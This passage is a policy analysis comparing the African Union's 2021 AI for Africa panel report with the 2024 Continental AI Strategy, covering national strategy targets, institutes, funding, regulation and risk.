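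Chapter 7's most distinctive question is how to ensure that the values built into artificial agents "agree with our values in Africa", and not only with Western ethics. The report doesn't answer it. Chapter 5 mentions a human-centred social view of the world, and chapter 8 calls for research into AI theories based on African values, but neither specifies which values a programmer should use. A single list wouldn't suit everyone, since the diversity principle emphasises differences within Africa. Precision evaluation can show that a system works badly for one ethnic group, but it can't settle ethical questions such as what a care robot owes to an elderly patient's family.

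### The institute and the 30-country target

The panel proposes an African Institute for AI to connect national institutes and university researchers. It would write guidelines, collect software tools, help people find training and advise governments on regulation. Cyril Ramaphosa, then the AU's new chairperson, had proposed an Africa AI Forum, where governments could discuss what form the institute should take. The institute would have no power to inspect or fine anyone, and the panel names neither a host country nor a source of money.

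The panel also wants at least 30 African countries to have AI policies within five years. This target comes from AI4D, a network for AI and development, which published it along with the targets for PhDs and centres of excellence after sixty experts met in Nairobi in April 2019. The report's executive summary repeats all three, in places almost word for word. The experts also proposed investing $1 billion. The summary uses their phrase "collective investment" but leaves out the amount.

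Counted from August 2021, the five-year deadline fell in August 2026. In April 2026, the OECD listed 17 countries with national strategies, and the trade publication AlgeriaTech reported 16. Including South Africa, Togo and Uganda, which were still developing theirs, would raise the OECD's count to 20. The news site iAfrica had counted only nine in mid-2025, so definitions evidently differ, but all of these counts are well short of 30.

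### Contradictory counts and a missing section

The 2021 report contradicts itself on which African countries were working on AI strategies. The executive summary counts only Kenya and the introduction adds Tunisia, but chapter 5 states that no African country had developed a specific strategy. None of these matches the OECD's dates:

| Country | Treatment in the 2021 report | Strategy adopted |
|---|---|---|
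| Mauritius | No strategy mentioned | 2018 |
| Egypt | No strategy mentioned | 2020 |
| Tunisia | Listed in the introduction | 2022 |
| Kenya | Listed in the summary and introduction | 2025 |

The report thus leaves out the two countries that had strategies and highlights two that didn't yet. The mistake in the summary probably comes from AI4D, which made the claim about Kenya only for the 46 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. AUDA-NEPAD extended it to all AU members. Even the narrower claim left out Mauritius, which had finished its strategy the year before. As a result, chapter 5 offers governments the examples of Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates, but not the two African strategies.

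Chapter 10 has a more serious gap. The table of contents lists a section 10.4 on designing "policy and regulatory interventions", but the text goes straight from software tools to funding, which is numbered 10.4 instead. AUDA-NEPAD's French edition has the same mismatch, so this isn't a printing error in one language. The AI for Africa report still tells countries in its conclusion to design such interventions. An official looking for advice on regulation in the final recommendations would find none and would have to go back to chapter 5.

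### Enforcement and foreign companies

Chapter 5 has little on enforcement. It tells governments to work out which institutions would enforce the rules and what they would cost, and suggests that a lack of expertise may explain why so few rules exist. It doesn't propose a regulator, inspections or penalties.

Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) reports that 35 African countries have data protection laws, but few have regulators with the technical capacity to audit an algorithm. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) warn that many governments are adopting AI policies without considering whether they suit local conditions or can be carried out. The panel itself warns against copying foreign frameworks, but its target may encourage such policies because it only counts how many countries have one, so thirty countries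 could meet it without enforcing any.

Foreign companies are the hardest to regulate, because they build many of the systems Africans use and run them from abroad. The panel mainly wants to reduce dependence on them. It recommends that governments buy African AI and that Africans create and host more of their own online services, for national security. It doesn't explain how a regulator in Lusaka could make a company in California hand over its test results or compensate an injured patient. The OECD suggests taxing local revenue and attaching conditions to market access, but acknowledges that options are limited.

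Dependence also affects data and labour. Africa has 2% of the world's data centres, and the Stimson Center warns of harmful data extraction and exploitative working conditions there. The panel welcomes data labelling as a source of jobs in South African townships and wants foreign companies to outsource more AI work to Africa, but it proposes no minimum pay or working standards for these workers.

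## From the 2021 report to the Continental AI Strategy

In July 2024, almost three years after the date on the panel's report, AU ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The AU Commission wrote it, although AUDA-NEPAD and the panel had been drafting a continental strategy of their own. The strategy cites the 2021 report once and shares many of its aims, but it doesn't credit the panel with any recommendation and keeps none of the report's numerical targets.

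### Who wrote what

| Document | Date | Authors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 report | August 2021 | The panel, its secretariat and outside researchers | Advice to governments |
| White paper | June 2023 | The panel, its secretariat and outside researchers | Advice to governments |
| Draft roadmap for 2024–2033 | February 2024 | The panel and its secretariat | Draft |
| Draft Continental AI Strategy | May 2024 | The AU Commission, with support from UNESCO | Draft |
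| Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | The AU Commission, with support from UNESCO | AU policy |
| AI Roadmap for Africa 2025–2030 | February 2025 | AUDA-NEPAD, under the panel's guidance | Practical guide for governments |

The white paper and both roadmaps name Gassama as chair of the panel. Like the 2021 report, all three are collective works, so their wording can't be attributed to her personally either. The Commission thanks about fifty people for their work on the final Strategy, but not Gassama or the panel.

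The Strategy has the most political weight of the six because the AU's Executive Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, adopted it in Accra. But it is a policy, not a treaty, so a government that ignores it breaks no law. A treaty would have bound the countries that ratified it, but treaties are slow to take effect. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and it came into force only in June 2023.

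The white paper, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), is dated June 2023 inside. It drew on a wider group than the 2021 report. Five of its 23 researchers from outside the agency were based in South Africa, compared with seven of 13 in 2021. Its introduction repeats passages from the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI almost word for word, with Africa in place of Europe, although the panel had warned governments against copying foreign frameworks. A warning about fragmenting "the single market" and a reference to a "Commission Report accompanying this White Paper" are left over from the European text.

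### Why the AU had two texts

Two groups of ministers had asked for work on AI, and the request from the ministers for education, science and technology led to the panel. The ministers for communication met in Sharm El Sheikh in 2019 and called for a working group on AI to study a common African position, a training framework and a think tank. The communication ministers approved an outline of a strategy in November 2023. Early in 2024, the Executive Council endorsed the outline and told the Commission to produce the full text quickly. The Commission consulted experts and other interested groups online in April, had a draft in May and won approval for it in July.

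By then AUDA-NEPAD had been working on a strategy for over a year. TechCabal's *Where is Africa in the global conversation on regulating AI?* (2023) mentions that in May 2023 the agency was preparing an AU "Continental Strategy For Africa". According to ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, the AU developed a strategy in 2023 but didn't publish it, and planned to endorse it at the February 2024 summit. This was probably the strategy AUDA-NEPAD had been preparing.

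In the white paper, AUDA-NEPAD uses the abbreviation ACSA for "African Union Artificial Intelligence Continental Strategy for Africa". In the draft of February 2024, it keeps the abbreviation, but calls the text a roadmap "contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI", which the letters no longer match. The agency seems to have given up its claim to the main strategy at about the time the Executive Council gave the job to the Commission.

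None of this was obvious to outsiders. CIPESA (2024), an African organisation that works on internet policy, wrote that the white paper was expected to make the continent's disparate rules more coherent, but a few months later the ministers adopted a different document.

The 2025 roadmap is an attempt to fit the two lines of work together. AUDA-NEPAD presents the Strategy as high-level policy and the roadmap as the steps, timelines and milestones for carrying it out. This division is sensible, but the roadmap's main headings (skills, infrastructure and data, conditions for development, the economy, partnerships and monitoring) come from the agency's February 2024 draft, which predates the Strategy. Reducing risk, one of the Commission's main focus areas, doesn't have its own heading. An official carrying out the Strategy section by section would have to work out which part of the roadmap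 applied to each one.

### What the Strategy took from the panel

The 2021 report had little documented influence on the Strategy. The Commission describes the report in one paragraph, in a list of regional initiatives that also includes work by the African Development Bank, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and Smart Africa. The footnote links to a news item about a panel meeting in Rwanda rather than to the report. The Commission doesn't mention the white paper or the draft roadmap.

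Three people from AUDA-NEPAD contributed to the Strategy, and the agency had experts on the task force that guided it. They may well have brought the panel's ideas with them, but none of the people named in the white paper appears in the Strategy's acknowledgements.

Other similarities suggest influence but prove little. The Commission's health section mentions systems that track cancer patients, which resembles the Ugandan example in the 2021 report, but it gives no source. Both texts also contain the claim that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035. The Commission attributes this to PwC and gets PwC's worldwide figure right, but makes a new mistake by crediting PwC with a gain of $1.5 trillion for Africa alone, more than PwC gave for the wider region that includes Africa. Calls for better electricity, more data and more training are even weaker evidence, because almost anyone writing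 about AI in Africa would make them.

The panel's influence on AUDA-NEPAD's own texts is much easier to show. Vukosi Marivate, Darlington Akogo and William Wasswa worked on the 2021 report, the white paper and both roadmaps, and the panel is an author of the white paper and the draft roadmap.

### The report and the Strategy compared

| Subject | 2021 report | Continental AI Strategy |
|---|---|---|
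| National strategies | At least 30 countries within five years | All member states, with no target number |
| Continental institute | A new African Institute for AI | Existing centres of excellence, an advisory board and an ethics board |
| Data | Governments publish data and the AU combines them | National data policies, regional pools and rules for transfers across borders |
| Skills | Numerical targets for PhDs and young people | No numerical targets, but more groups to train |
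| Weapons | Join a ban on offensive autonomous weapons | Set up an expert group and take a larger part in global talks |
| Disinformation | "Highly restrictive" rules on deepfakes and fake news | Media literacy and a legal framework for digital platforms |
| Safety | A principle that AI should never have autonomous power to harm people | Technical standards, a centre of excellence and an annual conference |

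The Strategy gives better advice on regulation than the 2021 report. The Commission tells governments to start with the laws they already have, on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and competition, then look for gaps, such as AI in medical devices or public procurement. It wants independent national bodies that can enforce standards and give people redress. It also recommends public registers of AI systems, with details of who might be affected, any incidents and how to complain. A register would help a patient or borrower who doesn't know that software made a decision about them. The Strategy recommends impact assessments before and after a system comes into use, but nothing as specific as precision evaluation, and it doesn't tell regulators to check accuracy for each demographic group.

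The white paper had kept the panel's idea of an institute, in the form of an African Artificial Intelligence Research Institute that would work in several countries. The Commission chose the cheaper option of having existing centres specialise in farming, health, education, climate and AI safety. This could start sooner, provided that suitable centres exist and someone pays for the extra work.

The Continental AI Strategy also omits the panel's supercomputing project. The African Union estimates that Africa had 1.8% of the world's 5,364 large data centres in 2023, or about 97, and that only about a tenth of the continent's demand for data centres was being met. It says investment in computing is important, but its recommendations are mostly for research, forums and awareness-raising.

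The Commission adds judges, members of parliament, diplomats and journalists to the groups that should receive skills training, along with unemployed young people and school dropouts. Training judges and legislators is an improvement, since they will have to write and apply the rules.

The Commission explains the military danger better than the panel did but asks for less. It describes a system that wrongly predicts a conflict. The country using it raises its defences, its neighbour sees a threat and does the same, and each reaction seems to confirm the other side's fears. Yet the Commission takes no position on banning autonomous weapons. It cites a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that calls on states to maintain human control over AI, but does not recommend this itself.

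In May 2024, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) recommended effective regulation of AI-based surveillance, particularly where it compromises the work of groups that defend people's rights. The final version still describes unlawful surveillance as a danger but omits this recommendation. It also adds a legal framework to regulate digital platforms to its recommendations on disinformation. A government could use such a framework against its critics, much as it could use the panel's proposed rules on fake news, and the final Strategy offers those critics less protection than the draft did.

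### How the treatment of risk changed

Unlike the panel, which put unemployment and inequality first, the Commission doesn't rank risks but sorts them into four categories:

- **Environmental risks** include carbon emissions, electronic waste and the fresh water that data centres use for cooling.
- **System-level risks** are bias and discrimination, and threats to privacy.
- **Structural risks** are wider gaps between men and women, job losses, unequal access to AI and the use of creative work without permission.
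- **Risks to African values** include hate speech, election manipulation, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

Job losses are now one concern among many. Part of the reason may be generative AI, which became widely used only after the panel had written its report, and which the Commission blames for worsening disinformation, surveillance and copyright violations. Under the category of African values, the Commission also partly answers the panel's open question about which values AI should reflect. It names one, Ubuntu, which it describes as respect for the community over the individual, and lists harms to look for, such as software that misrepresents indigenous knowledge. Regulators could use this to review an AI system, although it still isn't enough for a programmer to build one.

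The four categories leave out military AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, which come up only in a later section on safety and security. There, the Commission describes safety mainly as keeping intruders out and preventing data breaches. This omits systems that do something dangerous without any intruder, which is what worries researchers who work on the control problem. Some of the Commission's other proposals would help with this problem, such as rewards for people who find faults in AI systems and an ethics board to review plans for new large-scale systems.

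The Continental AI Strategy also omits the word "fictional", which the panel applied to doomsday scenarios in 2021. AUDA-NEPAD had used the word in the white paper for self-aware AI, a different and narrower claim. The Commission wants to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "planetary and existential risks of AI", but proposes no specific measures against existential risk within Africa. In the draft, a new African Alliance on AI, a political bloc of member states, would have led Africa's part in these debates. The African Union also defined AGI in the draft and noted that it did not yet exist, but doesn't discuss it in the final text.

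### The 2021 targets at the end of 2026

The OECD's count of 17 national strategies in April 2026 was well short of the panel's target of 30, which fell due that August. Libya launched one in June, according to Whitehead's *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (2026), which would make 18. Others were close:

- Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide its AI plans for 2026–2030, according to Whitehead's *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (2026).
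- Gabon was still finalising its strategy in late November, according to Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026).
- South Africa withdrew its policy in April and is missing from the World Bank's map of national strategies, according to Whitehead's *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026).

Adding all three, plus Togo and Uganda, would bring the total to only 23.

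The number of national strategies has still grown quickly. The Commission listed five in May 2024 and six in July, when it added Algeria. Its list omits Tunisia, which the OECD credits with a strategy from 2022, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable.

It is harder to say how much credit the AU deserves. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, describes several states as turning the AU's guidance into national action. But Rwanda published its first AI policy in 2023, before the Strategy existed, and the Commission noted in 2024 that Kenya, Nigeria and eight other countries were already taking steps towards policies. Many of these countries would probably have finished their policies without the AU.

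The deadline for 400 PhDs, counted from the report's date, has also passed. The Strategy gives neither a target nor a baseline for AI doctorates. It also gives neither for the number of trained young people, although the target of 50 million runs until 2063. In February 2025, AUDA-NEPAD was still planning a dashboard to track AI progress across the member states. If it counted graduates, it would at least show whether the 2063 target is realistic.

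The deadline for the centres of excellence is 2030. Congo-Brazzaville has had an African research centre for AI since 2022, set up with help from the UN's economic commission for Africa, and Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda have national centres. There may be others, since the AU evidently lacked a full list in 2024, when the Commission asked for an inventory of existing centres. The Congolese centre is the closest match to the panel's institute, since its aims include training and African control of digital tools, but it isn't the AU body that the panel described.

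The proposed fund has gone through several versions. In the white paper, AUDA-NEPAD proposed an AU AI Fund of $100 million over five years, with 70% for start-up companies and 30% for research. That would be $20 million a year, or about $364,000 a year per member state. The $100 million total is less than Canada alone committed to its AI strategy. The Commission proposed a regional fund without giving a size. In April 2025, a summit in Kigali produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which called for a fund of $60 billion, 600 times the white paper's figure. The same summit announced an Africa AI Council, which could take on some of the coordinating work the panel had intended for its institute. The declaration did not itself supply money for the fund, and how much governments and companies will contribute remains uncertain.

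Shared computing was still a plan in early 2025, when AUDA-NEPAD listed the lack of data centres and computing power among the main barriers to AI in Africa. Governments have since shown more interest in building their own infrastructure. Ndege (2026) reports in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* that AI was a central topic when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026. According to Williams, Kenya plans data centres, computing platforms and datasets for training models locally, along with more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027. Large economies may be able to afford this, but the panel's case for pooling was strongest for small countries, which could be left to rent computing power from their neighbours or from foreign companies.

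### Money, enforcement and foreign companies

The Strategy's most serious weakness is that ministers adopted it without a budget. In the draft, the African Union put the cost at "ZZZ million", a placeholder, and referred readers to an appendix with costs, targets and a schedule. The final version omits both. The Commission says it will write a five-year implementation plan, find new sources of finance and hold two forums on funding. Governments and AU bodies are to raise money and set up institutions in 2025 and 2026, review progress in 2027 and begin the core projects only in 2028. The Strategy runs to 2030, so those projects would have at most three years, which leaves little room for delay.

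Enforcement is another weakness. The independent regulators that the Commission wants would address much of the criticism of the 2021 report, but they would face the same shortage of technical skills that Tech Labari found in data protection authorities. The Commission replies that the AU will train officials and adapt its support to each country's level of development. That is the right approach, but it depends on the missing budget.

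The Commission also wants African governments and companies to provide most of the investment so that the continent controls its own AI, yet it describes African private finance as insignificant and asks foreign companies for money and technical assistance. It had outside help with the Strategy itself. It thanked UNESCO for "Technical and Financial support" in the draft, but only for technical support in the final version. Accepting this help was reasonable for a body with few AI specialists, and AU ministers still had the final say over the text.

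Dependence on foreign companies is harder to justify or to end. The Commission acknowledges that the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and India dominate AI development. Its proposed ethics board would review applications from groups that want to build large systems with significant effects on African societies, but most such groups are outside Africa and have no obvious reason to apply. The board would have more influence if governments refused to buy systems it hadn't reviewed. The Commission recommends standards for public procurement but doesn't connect them to the board.
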